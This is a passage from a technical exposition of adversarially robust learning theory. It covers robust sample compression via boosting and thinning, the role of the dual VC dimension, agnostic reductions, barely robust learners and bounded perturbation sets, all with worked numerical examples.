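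For the training example at 3, the list starts with the point 3, which only the threshold at 3 misclassifies. The first attack returns a point such as 2.5, which every pool member classifies correctly. The second attack returns nothing, because [2, 4] contains only these two kinds of points.

### How many groups there can be

A table with p columns could have as many as 2^p different rows, which is finite but too many to be useful. The number of boosting rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of representatives, so it would be of order p, which is usually far larger than m. The final vote could then depend on the entire training set, in which case there would be no compression.

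Sauer's lemma gives a much smaller number. Consider only the inflated points with label 0. A pool member errs at such a point exactly when it outputs 1, so the row of errors is simply the row of outputs. The pool is part of H, so points can't shatter more than d* of its members, and for p ≥ d* there are at most

C(p, 0) + C(p, 1) + … + C(p, d*) ≤ (ep/d*)^d*

different rows. For the points with label 1, the errors are the outputs with 0 and 1 exchanged, which leaves the number of different rows unchanged. Allowing both labels therefore at most doubles the count.

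Montasser and colleagues leave out this factor of 2. They treat the errors for both labels as a single class and bound its VC dimension by d*, but the dimension can exceed d*. For example, three hypotheses from the hard class with one private point each have d* = 1, because no two of them output 0 at the same point. If the third hypothesis gives the true labels, the first two both err at its private point, each errs alone at its own, and neither errs anywhere else. All four patterns of errors for two hypotheses therefore occur, so the class of errors has VC dimension at least 2. The theorem still holds with the correction, since doubling the count adds only ln 2 to its logarithm.

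Linear classifiers in the plane, which have d = 3 and d* = 2, illustrate the lemma. Each pool member has a boundary line, and p lines cut the plane into at most 1 + p + p(p − 1)/2 regions, which is the sum in Sauer's lemma for d* = 2. Every pool member's output is constant within a region, so all points in a region have the same row. With m = 1,000 and n = 3, the pool has up to about 166 million members and the plane has up to about 1.4 × 10^16 regions, far fewer than the 2^(166 million) conceivable rows.

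To get a bound in terms of the training set, we insert the size of the pool. With n = d, the count for one label is at most

(e · (em/d)^d)^d* ≤ (e²m/d)^(d·d*),

where the last step uses e ≤ e^d. For the linear classifiers this gives about 2.2 × 10^20, with a natural logarithm of about 47. If n is larger than d, the exponent becomes n·d*. Montasser and colleagues write d·d* anyway, although their n may be several times d. Since n is a fixed multiple of d, this changes the logarithm only by a constant factor.

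The count is very large when the dual dimension d* is large. For a class with d = 10 and d* = 2,047, the logarithm of the bound at m = 10,000 is about 182,000. Hanneke and Shaeiri's later proof avoids this problem because it doesn't use an inflated set.

### Why the balls don't enter the count

The bound depends on m, n and d*, but not on any property of the perturbation sets. Changing U can change which hypotheses RERM returns and where they err, and therefore the groups, but the number of groups can't exceed the bound. A perturbation set contributes at most one representative for each distinct row, whether it is an interval, a high-dimensional ball or a scattered collection of points.

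Suppose the inputs are million-pixel images, the adversary can change each pixel by up to ρ, and H consists of thresholds on the brightness of one particular pixel. For 1,000 training images and n = 2, the pool has at most 499,500 members. Since d* = 1, there are at most 499,501 groups for each label, or 999,002 in total. A grid with only two values per pixel would have 2^1,000,000 points in each perturbation set.

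The number of pixels does matter if the hypothesis class becomes richer as it increases. For linear separators that use all the pixels, both d and d* grow with the input dimension, so the bound grows too. This growth comes from the class, and enlarging the adversary's perturbation ball doesn't add to it.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022) studies learning with tolerance when the perturbation sets are balls in a metric space. Its bounds on the number of examples depend on the doubling dimension, which measures how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball. The bound grows exponentially with this dimension for a method that trains on random perturbations and smooths the resulting predictor, but only linearly for the paper's compression scheme. Neither bound contains d*, so these methods can need far fewer examples when the doubling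 dimension is low and d* is exponential in d.

In Montasser and colleagues' construction, the realizability assumption still depends on the radius of the balls. With the four training examples above, the construction works for any radius below 1.5. At 1.5, the balls around 3 and 6 meet at 4.5, which would need both labels.

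## How does boosting compress the finite set, and what sample bound follows?

Once the learner has the representatives, it needs a list of pool members such that, at each representative, more than half are correct. Their majority vote then has zero empirical robust risk. The list must also be short, because the learner keeps n training examples for each voter. Montasser and colleagues first use boosting to build a list in which well over half of the voters are correct at each representative, and then discard most of the list.

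The example with four training points is too easy to show this, because its pool contains a threshold, 4.5, that is correct everywhere on its own. A version of the hard class with private points is more useful. It has the points 3, 6, 9, …, 3,003, all with label 1, and one hypothesis for each of these 1,001 points. The hypothesis hᵢ outputs 0 only at its private point 3i + 0.5, and the adversary can move an input by up to 1. At most one hypothesis outputs 0 at any given input, so d = d* = 1. If 3,003 never occurs and the training set consists of the other 1,000 points, only h₁₀₀₁ has zero empirical robust risk.

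Let n = 4, and suppose RERM returns the lowest-numbered hypothesis that makes no robust error on its four examples. Four examples rule out at most four hypotheses, so RERM always returns one of h₁ to h₅. The training set has about 41 billion subsets of size 4, but the pool has only these five members. The inflated points fall into six groups according to which pool members err on them. One group contains all the points where no pool member errs, and we can take 3 as its representative. The other groups are the single points 3.5, 6.5, 9.5, 12.5 and 15.5, and one pool member errs at each. No pool member is correct at all six representatives, so the learner has to combine several.

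### A weak hypothesis for every weighting

Boosting gives the representatives weights that add up to 1 and changes these weights between rounds. The weighted error of a hypothesis is the total weight of the representatives it misclassifies. For boosting to work here, the pool must contain a weak hypothesis, one with weighted error below 1/3, for any weighting that may come up.

The first half of the argument is ordinary learning theory. Draw n representatives independently, each with probability equal to its weight. A single hypothesis with weighted error of at least 1/3 is correct on all n draws with probability at most (2/3)^n. H may contain infinitely many such hypotheses, but Sauer's lemma limits how many different labellings they produce. A standard form of the resulting bound says that the probability that any of them is correct on all n draws is below

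2 · (2en/d)^d · 2^(−n/6).

At n = 60d this is less than 1, so with positive probability every hypothesis in H that is correct on the drawn representatives has weighted error below 1/3. So for each weighting, some set of at most n representatives has this property. Montasser and colleagues only need n to be of order d. This n doesn't depend on the total number of representatives.

In the example, four representatives are enough. Of the five private points, the one with the lowest weight has weight at most 1/5 and can be left out. A pool member that is correct on the other four can err only at that point, so its weighted error is at most 1/5.

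### Replacing the points by their parents

Under the compression lemma, the learner can keep only original examples, so it replaces each chosen representative with its parent. If two representatives share a parent, the learner adds any other training examples until it has n examples.

The pool contains the output of RERM on every set of n training examples, so it contains the hypothesis that RERM outputs on the parents. This hypothesis is correct on every perturbation of the parents, including the chosen representatives. By the argument from learning theory, every hypothesis in H that is correct on the chosen representatives has weighted error below 1/3, so this one does too.

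The argument covers *every* such hypothesis, which matters because a guarantee about one learning algorithm trained on the representatives would not apply to RERM, which gets different data here. RERM must also be correct on more perturbations, but meeting these extra requirements can't take a hypothesis outside the guarantee.

Suppose 9.5 has the lowest weight of the five private points in the example. The parents of the other four are 3, 6, 12 and 15. RERM on these four parents rules out h₁, h₂, h₄ and h₅, so it returns h₃, which errs only at 9.5.

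The learner can compute the weighted error of every pool member and choose the one with the lowest error, which the argument guarantees is below 1/3, so it doesn't have to find the right set of representatives. It then records the n training examples that produced this pool member.

### Boosting until 5/9 of the voters are correct

Montasser and colleagues use α-Boost, a boosting algorithm from Schapire and Freund's 2012 textbook. It fixes a small positive number α in advance and starts with equal weights on the s representatives. In each round, it picks a weak hypothesis for the current weights, multiplies the weight of each representative that hypothesis labels correctly by e^(−2α), and rescales the weights to sum to 1. After T rounds, each of the T chosen hypotheses has one vote, and the same hypothesis may appear more than once.

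With α = 1/12, the factor e^(−2α) is about 0.85. In the example, all six representatives start with weight 1/6. If the algorithm picked h₁ six times in a row, the weight of the representative 3.5 would rise to about 0.35, so h₁ would no longer be a weak hypothesis and the algorithm would have to pick another. If it always picks a pool member with the lowest weighted error, it picks h₁ through h₅ in turn. After five rounds, four of the five voters are correct at each private point.

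The general guarantee follows from keeping track of the weights without rescaling. Suppose the chosen hypotheses are correct at a certain representative in c of the T rounds. Its weight is then e^(−2αc)/s. In each round, at least 2/3 of the total weight lies on representatives that the weak hypothesis labels correctly, so the total falls to at most 1 − (2/3)(1 − e^(−2α)) times its previous value. Since no single weight can exceed the total,

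e^(−2αc)/s ≤ exp( −(2/3)(1 − e^(−2α)) T ).

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that 1 − e^(−2α) is at least 2α(1 − α), we get

c/T ≥ 2/3 − (2/3)α − ln(s)/(2αT).

So every representative gets nearly the 2/3 that a weak hypothesis gets on average. The term (2/3)α is the cost of a large step size, and the last term shrinks with the number of rounds. For α = 1/12 and T = 108 ln s (rounded up), the two terms come to at most 1/18 each, which leaves

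c/T ≥ 2/3 − 1/9 = 5/9.

So at each representative, at least 5/9 of the voters are correct. The same is true at every inflated point, because each voter errs on either all the points in a group or none of them. For the six representatives in the example, the formula gives 194 rounds, although five are enough.

The majority vote now has zero empirical robust risk, and it depends on at most nT training examples. The logarithm of the number of representatives is of order d·d*·log(m/d), and so is T. With n of order d, the learner keeps

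O(d² · d* · log(m/d))

examples. For large m, this is already much smaller than the training set, and the compression lemma gives a finite sample bound. But the number of kept examples still grows with m, and it contains an extra factor of d that comes from the size of the pool.

### Thinning the vote

A majority vote needs only slightly more than 1/2 of the voters to be correct, so the 5/9 share can drop a little. Suppose the learner draws N voters at random, with replacement, from the list of T. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of correct voters at any given representative falls by 1/18 or more with probability at most e^(−N/162). A union bound over all s representatives would require N to be more than 162 ln s, which is no improvement on T.

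Moran and Yehudayoff avoided this problem for ordinary compression, and Montasser and colleagues use the same technique. It applies uniform convergence with the roles of points and hypotheses swapped. The learner samples voters to estimate, for every input z, the share of the full list that outputs 1 at z, whereas in the usual setting it samples points to estimate the error of every hypothesis. The voters all belong to H, so the relevant VC dimension is at most d*. By the classical theorem, a random sample of order d*/η² voters has a positive probability of giving estimates within η of the true share at every input simultaneously. The estimates are equally accurate for the share that outputs 0, which is one minus the share that outputs 1.

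With η slightly below 1/18, this gives N = O(d*) voters, regardless of m, T and the number of representatives. At every inflated point, the share of correct voters is more than

5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2,

so the majority vote of the N voters is still correct on all perturbations of all training examples. (The last display in Montasser and colleagues' proof divides the sum over the N voters by T. It should divide by N.)

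In the example, the learner can keep h₁, h₂ and h₃. RERM rebuilds h₁ from training examples 6, 9, 12 and 15, h₂ from 3, 9, 12 and 15, and h₃ from 3, 6, 12 and 15. The compressed sequence therefore has 12 entries, taken from five different training examples. At most one of the three is wrong on any input, so their majority vote is correct on every perturbation of all 1,000 training examples. With k = 12, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the compression lemma bounds the robust risk by about 8.9%, while the true robust risk is zero.

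The constants in the general proof are much worse. *Sample Compression for Real-Valued Learners* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and Sadigurschi, 2018) uses 64 · (2,309 + 16d*) voters for a tolerance of 1/8. A random draw of this size succeeds with probability at least 1/2, so the learner can draw again after a failure. For d* = 1 there are 148,800 voters, and with n = 60 the learner would keep about 8.9 million examples. The proof therefore shows how the size of the scheme grows with d and d*, but its constants are little help in estimating how many examples a real problem needs.

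Thinning is also why the voters have to come from a simple class, even though the final vote may lie outside H. Moran and Yehudayoff describe a learner for the class whose only hypothesis outputs 0 everywhere. The learner returns a predictor that is 0 on most inputs and encodes its three training points in binary on the few that remain. It is a valid PAC learner, but the VC dimension of its set of possible outputs grows with the number of inputs. If this learner replaced RERM, a bounded number of voters would not be guaranteed to be enough.

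### From kept examples to a sample bound

The reconstruction function takes a sequence of k = nN training examples and cuts it into N blocks of n. It runs RERM on each block and returns the majority vote of the N outputs. The order of the sequence tells it which examples belong together. The function depends on U and on the choice of RERM, n and N, all of which the learner fixes before seeing any data, as the compression lemma requires. Since n is of order d and N is of order d*, the size of this robust compression scheme is

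k = O(d · d*).

The lemma bounds the robust risk by (k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k). If m is at least 2k, the denominator is at least m/2, and the bound is at most

2(k ln m + ln(1/δ))/m.

This is at most ε if each of the two terms is at most ε/2. The term with ln(1/δ) requires m ≥ (4/ε) ln(1/δ). The other requires m ≥ (4k/ε) ln m, where m appears on both sides. It holds whenever m ≥ (8k/ε) ln(4k/ε), because m ≥ 2a ln a implies m ≥ a ln m for any a of the size we have here. It is therefore enough to have

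m ≥ max( (8k/ε) ln(4k/ε), (4/ε) ln(1/δ) ).

Inserting the size of the scheme gives Montasser and colleagues' theorem for the realizable setting. For every hypothesis class H and every perturbation map U, the sample complexity is at most of order

(d·d*/ε) · log(d·d*/ε) + (1/ε) · log(1/δ).

No better sample bound for all VC classes and all perturbation maps was known until August 2026.

Without thinning, the same calculation gives a first term of order (d²·d*/ε) · log²(d·d*/ε). Thinning removes a factor of d and a logarithmic factor from this term. It also makes the bound independent of the number of representatives. A larger pool or more irregular perturbation sets may lead to more representatives and more rounds of boosting, but the learner still keeps only O(d·d*) examples.

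### What the dual dimension costs

The factor d in the size of the scheme is the number of examples it takes to rebuild one voter, and the factor d* is the number of voters. How serious the second factor is depends on the class. For halfspaces, d* is of order d, so the size of the scheme is of order d². For the worst classes, d* is 2^(d+1) − 1. The following table leaves out the constants:

| d | d·d* for halfspaces, with d* = d | Largest possible d* | d·d* at that maximum |
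|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 63 | 315 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,047 | 20,470 |
| 20 | 400 | 2,097,151 | 41,943,020 |

At d = 10 and ε = 0.05, the first term of the sample bound, again without its constant, is about 15,000 for halfspaces and about 5.3 million for the worst class. The second is nearly 350 times as large, although both classes have the same VC dimension and need about the same number of examples in ordinary classification.

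Using only the fact that d* is below 2^(d+1), Montasser and colleagues get a bound that doesn't mention the dual dimension:

2^O(d) · (1/ε) · log(1/ε) + O( (1/ε) · log(1/δ) ).

This is the exponential bound people usually quote, but it is far too loose for many classes. For example, Montasser notes that d* is at most polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold activations, so the bound in terms of d·d* is also polynomial.

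### What comes from the ordinary scheme

Most of this construction was already in Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme for ordinary classification. They also collect a pool of hypotheses from subsets of O(d) training examples, show that for every weighting of the examples the pool contains a hypothesis with weighted error at most 1/3, and take a majority vote of O(d*) pool members.

They use a minimax argument instead of boosting. In their game, one player picks a training example, the other picks a pool member, and the second player wins if the pool member is correct on the example. If the first player picks at random according to any known weighting, the second has a reply that wins with probability at least 2/3. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player also has a random strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 against every example. This strategy is a weighting of the pool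 members that gives the correct label at least 2/3 of the vote on each example. Thinning this weighted vote with a tolerance of 1/8 leaves the correct label with at least 13/24 of the vote, which is still a majority.

The minimax theorem shows that a good weighting exists, and boosting computes one that is nearly as good. Hanneke and colleagues therefore replaced the theorem with boosting, and Montasser and colleagues modified that version.

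An older scheme, which Moran and Yehudayoff trace to Freund and Schapire, used boosting without thinning and kept O(d log m) examples. Thinning replaced the factor log m with d*. Moran and Yehudayoff keep the examples as a set, with extra information recording which examples belong to which voter. This information takes up to k log k bits, so they give the size of their scheme as O(k log k), where k = O(d·d*). The robust lemma is stated for ordered sequences instead, but this changes the count only slightly. There are at most (em/k)^k sets of k examples and k^k values of the extra information, giving at most (em)^k combinations, compared with m^k sequences.

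Robustness adds the inflated set, the reduction to representatives, the replacement of points by their parents, and a version of the compression lemma for the robust loss. If U(x) contains only x, all of these become trivial, because the inflated set is the training set, every point is its own parent, and RERM is ordinary empirical risk minimization. The size of the scheme is of order d·d* in both cases, so with this method robustness increases the number of kept examples by at most a constant factor.

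The size of the compression scheme affects the sample bound in robust learning but not in ordinary classification. In ordinary classification, uniform convergence guarantees that a number of examples roughly proportional to d is enough, whether a compression scheme has size d or 2^d. (Whether ordinary schemes of size O(d) always exist is still an open problem, according to Goldberg and colleagues.) The robust proof relies on compression, so its bound on the number of training examples includes the factor d*.

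### Computing cost

Montasser and colleagues' theorem bounds only the number of examples, and the learner needs an enormous amount of computation. It makes about m^d calls to RERM to build the pool. They estimate that it also needs on the order of m^(d·d*) time and space to store and update the representatives' weights. These exponents omit constant factors, so the actual requirements are higher.

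Even a small problem takes too much computation and memory to be practical. For linear classifiers in the plane (d = 3, d* = 2) and 1,000 training examples, the estimate is a billion calls to RERM and 10^18 weights. Storing the weights at eight bytes each would take 8 million terabytes. For a class with d = 10, d* = 2,047 and 10,000 training examples, the estimate rises to 10^40 calls and 10^81,880 weights. The rounds of boosting also can't run in parallel, because each weighting depends on the hypotheses chosen in earlier rounds.

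The ordinary version of the scheme takes far less computation. Hanneke and colleagues draw O(d) training examples according to the current weights and run the learning algorithm on them, which yields a weak hypothesis with reasonable probability. They never build a pool, and in expectation call the learning algorithm only about log m times. A robust learner could also draw representatives according to their weights and run RERM on the parents, but it first needs the representatives, whose definition depends on the errors of the whole pool. Montasser and colleagues left open whether a robust learner could use a number of RERM calls polynomial in d, d* and m without needing many more training examples.

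## What if no hypothesis in the class is perfectly robust?

The compression scheme needs a hypothesis in H that is correct on every perturbation of every training example, and there may not be one. No such hypothesis exists for the training examples at 0, 3, 6 and 9 when the adversary can move inputs by up to 2, because the points in [4, 5] are then perturbations of both 3 and 6, which have different labels.

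In the inflated set, these points get label 0 from their lowest-numbered parent, the example at 3. A predictor that is correct on the whole inflated set therefore fails on the example at 6.

A wrong label can make boosting fail even if no perturbation sets overlap. In the earlier setting, where the adversary can move inputs by up to 1, a fifth example at 12 might be labeled 0 by mistake. No threshold outputs 1 at 9 and 0 at 12. If boosting puts half of the weight on each of these two points, every threshold has weighted error of at least 1/2, so boosting has no weak hypothesis to continue with.

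In the agnostic setting, the learner only has to come within ε of H's best robust risk. Montasser and colleagues reduce this problem to the realizable one by adapting a reduction that David, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016) used for ordinary classification in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression*.

### Setting aside what the best hypothesis gets wrong

The learner first runs RERM on the training set S to get a hypothesis that fails on as few examples as possible. It then removes the examples where this hypothesis fails, leaving S′, a largest subset of S on which some hypothesis in H has zero empirical robust risk. In the example with four points and an adversary who can move inputs by up to 2, RERM might return the threshold at 3. That threshold fails only on the example at 3, so S′ consists of the examples at 0, 6 and 9. RERM could equally return the threshold at 6, which would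 leave 0, 3 and 9.

Suppose the learner now finds a predictor that is correct on all perturbations of the examples in S′. This predictor can fail only on examples outside S′, and the hypothesis from RERM failed on all of those. The predictor's empirical robust risk on S is therefore no higher than the lowest in H, which is 1/4 here.

This argument works because the robust loss is either 0 or 1. David and colleagues show that it fails for a loss with just three values. In their construction, labels and predictions are sets of at most K numbers. The loss is 0 if the two sets are equal, 1/2 if they differ but overlap, and 1 if they are disjoint. Each hypothesis predicts a single set for all inputs, so one example is enough to compress a realizable sample. Now take K examples, each labeled with a different single number. The hypothesis that predicts the set of all K numbers has loss 1/2 on every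 example. If K > 1, it is exactly right on none of them, so S′ would be empty. David and colleagues prove that any scheme of size below K/2 has an average loss of at least 3/4 on some sample of this kind.

### Boosting over whole examples

To find a predictor that is robustly correct on S′, the learner needs a weak learner. Fix any robust learner for the realizable setting, and let M be the number of examples it needs for ε = δ = 1/3. For any weighting of the examples in S′, we can treat the weights as a probability distribution. This distribution is robustly realizable, since one hypothesis is robustly correct on all of S′. If the learner draws M examples from it and trains on them, the result has weighted robust risk of at most 1/3 with probability at least 2/3. So some sequence of M examples from S′ produces a suitable weak predictor. (Montasser and colleagues give the probability as 1/3,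 but any positive probability is enough.)

The boosting algorithm is again α-Boost, but the weights now belong to the training examples instead of representatives of the inflated set. In each round, the algorithm multiplies an example's weight by e^(−2α) only if the weak predictor is correct on the example's entire perturbation set. A single bad perturbation leaves the weight unchanged before rescaling. If S′ has s examples, the calculation from the realizable scheme shows that after T rounds, the share of voters that are robustly correct on any given example is at least

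2/3 − (2/3)α − ln(s)/(2αT).

With α = 1/8, the second term is 1/12 and the third is 4 ln(s)/T. At T = 48 ln s the third term would also be 1/12, which leaves

2/3 − 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/2.

That could be a tie, so Montasser and colleagues use T = 1 + 48 ln s, which makes the third term smaller than 1/12 and the share larger than 1/2. For s = 1,000, this gives 333 rounds after rounding up, so at least 167 of the 333 voters are robustly correct on each example.

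If more than half of the voters are correct on all of U(x), then at each z in U(x) more than half are correct, so the majority vote is robustly correct on x. The converse is false. Suppose a training example is at 3, and three voters each err at only one point in its perturbation set, the first at 2.3, the second at 2.5 and the third at 2.7. Their majority vote is correct on the whole set, but none of them is robustly correct on the example, so boosting over whole examples wouldn't lower the example's weight in any of the three rounds. Boosting over the inflated set gives such voters credit for the perturbations they classify correctly, which is why RERM could supply its weak hypotheses. Here the weak learner must already have low robust risk, and its output may itself be a majority vote.

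In return, the learner needs neither an inflated set nor representatives. It keeps at most m weights, and the number of rounds depends only on the number of training examples.

### A compression bound that allows errors

Each voter depends on M training examples, so the final vote depends on a sequence of k = M·T examples. The learner can use T = 1 + 48 ln m (rounded up) whatever the size of S′, because extra rounds do no harm. So k is fixed before the learner receives the data. But the vote may still fail on examples outside S′, and the compression lemma applies only to predictors with zero empirical robust risk.

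The agnostic version again starts with k positions chosen without looking at the data. The other m − k examples are an independent test of the rebuilt predictor, whose robust failures on them we can count. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true robust risk exceeds the failure rate in this test by more than t with probability at most e^(−2(m−k)t²). A union bound over the m^k possible sequences then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rebuilt predictor satisfies

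R_U(rebuilt predictor; D) ≤ (failure rate on the other m − k examples) + √( (k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (2(m − k)) ).

Montasser and colleagues state the bound with the empirical robust risk on all of S instead of the failure rate on the examples that were not kept. That failure rate can be higher, because the vote may do better on the kept examples, but by at most k/(m − k). When m is at least 2k and at least 8, this difference is smaller than the square root in the bound, so it affects only the constants.

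For k = 20, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 9.7%, while the bound in the realizable lemma is 1.9%. With ten times as much data, the square root falls to about 3.4% and the realizable bound to 0.23%.

### Where 1/ε² and the squared logarithm come from

Let ĥ be the final vote and h* a hypothesis in H with the lowest robust risk. The compression bound compares the true risk of ĥ with its empirical risk, which is at most the empirical risk of h*. Since h* doesn't depend on the training set, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, without a union bound. Its empirical risk exceeds its true risk by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ/2. If we also allow the compression bound a failure probability of δ/2, then for m ≥ 2k and some constant C,

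R_U(ĥ; D) ≤ R_U(h*; D) + C · √( (M(1 + 48 ln m) ln m + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

The last term is at most ε once m is at least C²/ε² times the numerator under the root. The numerator contains ln² m, but for m of the required size we can replace ln m by a multiple of log(M/ε), as in the realizable calculation. The agnostic sample complexity is therefore at most of order

(M/ε²) · log²(M/ε) + (1/ε²) · log(1/δ).

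The factor 1/ε² arises because the learner has to estimate a failure rate that isn't zero. In the realizable setting, a single failure rules out a predictor, and one with robust risk ε is likely to fail within a few multiples of 1/ε tests. In the agnostic setting, the learner may have to tell a risk of 20% from one of 25%. The failure rate in a test on m examples fluctuates by about 1/√m, so detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. The fluctuations are smaller when the failure rate is low, and David and colleagues use a bound that accounts for this. If L is the empirical risk, the gap between true and empirical risk is at most √(e·L) + e, where e is of order (k log(m/k) + log(1/δ))/m. When L = 0, the bound reduces to e, as in the realizable setting.

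One of the two logarithms comes from the number of boosting rounds, which makes k grow with ln m. The other comes from the union bound over m^k sequences, and agnostic compression alone can't avoid it. *A New Lower Bound for Agnostic Learning with Sample Compression Schemes* (2018) proves a lower bound for schemes of size k that matches the known upper bounds, including a factor of log(m/k) under the square root.

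The logarithm from boosting is avoidable if a realizable compression scheme of fixed size is available. Cai and colleagues recall that in ordinary classification, applying such a scheme to S′ gives an agnostic scheme of the same size. The same works for the robust loss. Applied to S′, the scheme from the previous section keeps O(d·d*) examples, and the agnostic compression bound then gives a sample size of order

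(d·d*/ε²) · log(d·d*/ε) + (1/ε²) · log(1/δ).

Montasser and colleagues instead set M to their realizable sample bound, which is of order d·d*·log(d·d*). The first term in their agnostic theorem is therefore (d·d*·log(d·d*)/ε²) · log²(d·d*/ε), which is larger by two logarithmic factors.

The general reduction is still useful because it works with any realizable learner, whether or not that learner compresses. Montasser later combined it with bagging, for which M is of order d, which removed d* from the agnostic bound. Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the remaining logarithms with a method that doesn't use the reduction.

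The constants are again large. Even for M = 10, a million training examples give k = 6,650, and at δ = 0.01 the bound guarantees only that the vote's robust risk is within about 22 percentage points of the best in H.

### Learners that are robust on a small part of the data

Boosting over whole examples also works with weak learners whose robust risk is above 1/3, as long as it is below 1/2 by a fixed margin. But if each voter is robust on only 10% of the data, a majority vote need not be robust anywhere. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use such learners in the realizable setting, provided they are robust to a stronger adversary.

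The condition uses a larger perturbation set, U⁻¹(U)(x), which contains every unperturbed input that shares a possible perturbation with x. If U(x) is a ball of radius γ, the larger set is a ball of radius 2γ. A barely robust learner outputs, with high probability, a predictor that has low ordinary error and, for at least a fraction β of inputs x, gives every point in U⁻¹(U)(x) the same label. It must do so for every distribution on which the target classifier has zero robust risk.

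Robustness on U(x) alone would not be enough. Suppose the inputs come in pairs, (n, 1) with label 1 and (n, −1) with label 0, and the adversary can move either member of a pair to the midpoint (n, 0). The target classifier gives each midpoint an arbitrary bit as its label, and only the member of each pair whose label matches that bit ever occurs. A learner that guesses the bits at random makes no ordinary errors and is robust on half of the data in expectation. No learner can do much better when most pairs are absent from the training set, because it can't know their bits. Blum and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that boosting is impossible in general for β ≤ 1/2 if the learner is robust only on U(x). The guessing learner doesn't meet their stronger condition, because it labels (n, 1) and (n, −1) differently even though they share a perturbation.

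The β-RoBoost algorithm trains a first predictor h₁ and lets it abstain. Given a possibly perturbed input z, it considers every unperturbed input that z could have come from. If h₁ gives them all the same label, the algorithm outputs that label, and otherwise it abstains. It never abstains under attack where h₁ is robust on the larger set. Any label it outputs at a perturbation of x equals h₁(x), because x is one of the inputs considered, so an attack can force an abstention but can't turn a correct label into a wrong one.

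The algorithm then draws fresh examples, keeps only those on which an adversary could make h₁ abstain, and trains h₂ on them. It continues in this way and finally answers each input with the first predictor that doesn't abstain. After T rounds, at most a fraction (1 − β)^T of the data lies outside all the robust regions. If each predictor has ordinary error of at most ε′ on the distribution it trained on, the final robust risk is at most

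ε′/β + (1 − β)^T.

With β = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.005, this falls to about 9.2% after 30 rounds, so learners that are robust on 10% of the data yield a predictor that is robust on more than 90% of it.

A much smaller target would require a smaller ε′. At β = 0.1, a target of 1% requires an ordinary error of at most 0.05%. Blum and colleagues avoid this by adding a second layer of boosting, over whole examples. They run β-RoBoost only until the robust risk is 1/3, for which an ordinary error of β/6, or about 1.7%, is enough. α-Boost then uses the combined predictor as its weak learner and lowers the robust risk to any target.

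Blum and colleagues ran a small test of β-RoBoost with linear support vector machines. On the task of telling odd from even handwritten digits, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1, a single classifier had a robust accuracy of 48.1%, and two rounds raised it to 70.12%. With perturbations up to 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 73.9% to 80.05%. The filtering step requires computing which examples are robust, which is easy to do exactly for linear classifiers but much harder for neural networks. They also left open whether adversarial training keeps making progress on the examples on which earlier networks weren't robust.

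Together with the agnostic reduction, their theorem implies that barely robust learners are enough for agnostic robust learning. But Blum and colleagues note that the reduction isn't efficient when the learner is a black box. The reduction must find a largest robustly realizable subset of the training set, and there is no efficient way to do that using a learner with guarantees only for realizable data.

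## Can the method handle finite, slightly enlarged or unknown perturbation sets?

The general scheme works for any perturbation map, but it needs an enormous pool of hypotheses, and its sample bound contains the factor d*. Neither is needed if each input has only a few perturbations, or if the learner competes with hypotheses that face a slightly stronger adversary than it does. The scheme also relies on RERM and a full description of U. A learner that lacks one of these can still inflate and compress, but less efficiently.

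### At most K perturbations per input

If each perturbation set has at most K members, as when the adversary can only apply one of 50 fixed rotations to an image, the inflated set has at most mK points. The learner can then run boosting on it directly, without merging points or building a pool. In each round, it draws O(d) inflated points according to their weights, replaces them with their parents and runs RERM on the parents. If the resulting predictor has weighted error of 1/3 or more, it draws again.

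By the same calculation as in the agnostic reduction, a majority vote over 1 + 48 ln(mK) rounds is correct on the whole inflated set. For m = 1,000, this is 554 rounds when K = 100 and only 996 when K is a million. The learner keeps O(d) parents per round, so the scheme has size O(d·log(mK)). The compression lemma then gives a sample bound of order d·log K/ε, up to further logarithmic factors in d, 1/ε and log K. If d* is smaller than log(mK), the learner can thin the vote as before and keep only O(d·d*) examples.

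Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour had already studied this setting. Their method needs a number of training examples proportional to K log K and calls an ordinary empirical risk minimizer about K log² K times, according to *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020). Montasser and colleagues noted in their 2019 paper that their own approach replaces this roughly linear growth in K with roughly logarithmic growth.

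RERM does as well as compression here. In the later journal version of their paper, Attias and his co-authors proved that the robust loss class has VC dimension O(d·log K), a result Ashtiani and colleagues quote in 2025. A single call to RERM therefore learns H robustly from about d·log K/ε examples, again up to logarithmic factors.

The log K comes from a counting argument. A hypothesis's robust losses on q examples depend only on its labels at the examples' perturbations, and there are at most qK of these. By Sauer's lemma, H labels these points in at most (eqK/d)^d ways, so it can't produce all 2^q patterns of losses once q is well above d·log K. For d = 1 and K = 1,025, the exact form of the lemma rules out shattering more than 13 examples. The hard class with private points shatters 11 examples with perturbation sets of this size, so the bound is nearly tight.

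When K is large, even log₂ K can be too large. In the earlier example with million-pixel images and thresholds on the brightness of one pixel, log₂ K is a million even with only two values per pixel, while d·d* is 1.

### Using only an ordinary learner

RERM has to find a hypothesis that is correct on every perturbation at once, and most existing software only minimizes ordinary error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro therefore asked in 2020 whether an ordinary learner A is enough for robust learning when we can only run it on labelled data and look at its output. A may be improper, but the predictors it can output must form a class of finite VC dimension. Here d and d* refer to that class.

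Simply replacing RERM with A in the boosting procedure doesn't work. A fits the inflated points drawn in each round, but the learner can keep only their parents, and the choice of perturbations can't be recovered from the parents. Recording that choice would take about log K bits per point, which would make the sample bound depend on K again. The learner needs a predictor that it can rebuild from the parents alone, and Montasser and colleagues build one with a second boosting procedure inside the first.

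The inner procedure takes a small set of original examples and does the job of RERM:

1. List all perturbations of these examples, with their labels, and give them equal weights.
2. Draw points according to the weights and run A on them, repeating until the output has weighted error of at most 1/3.
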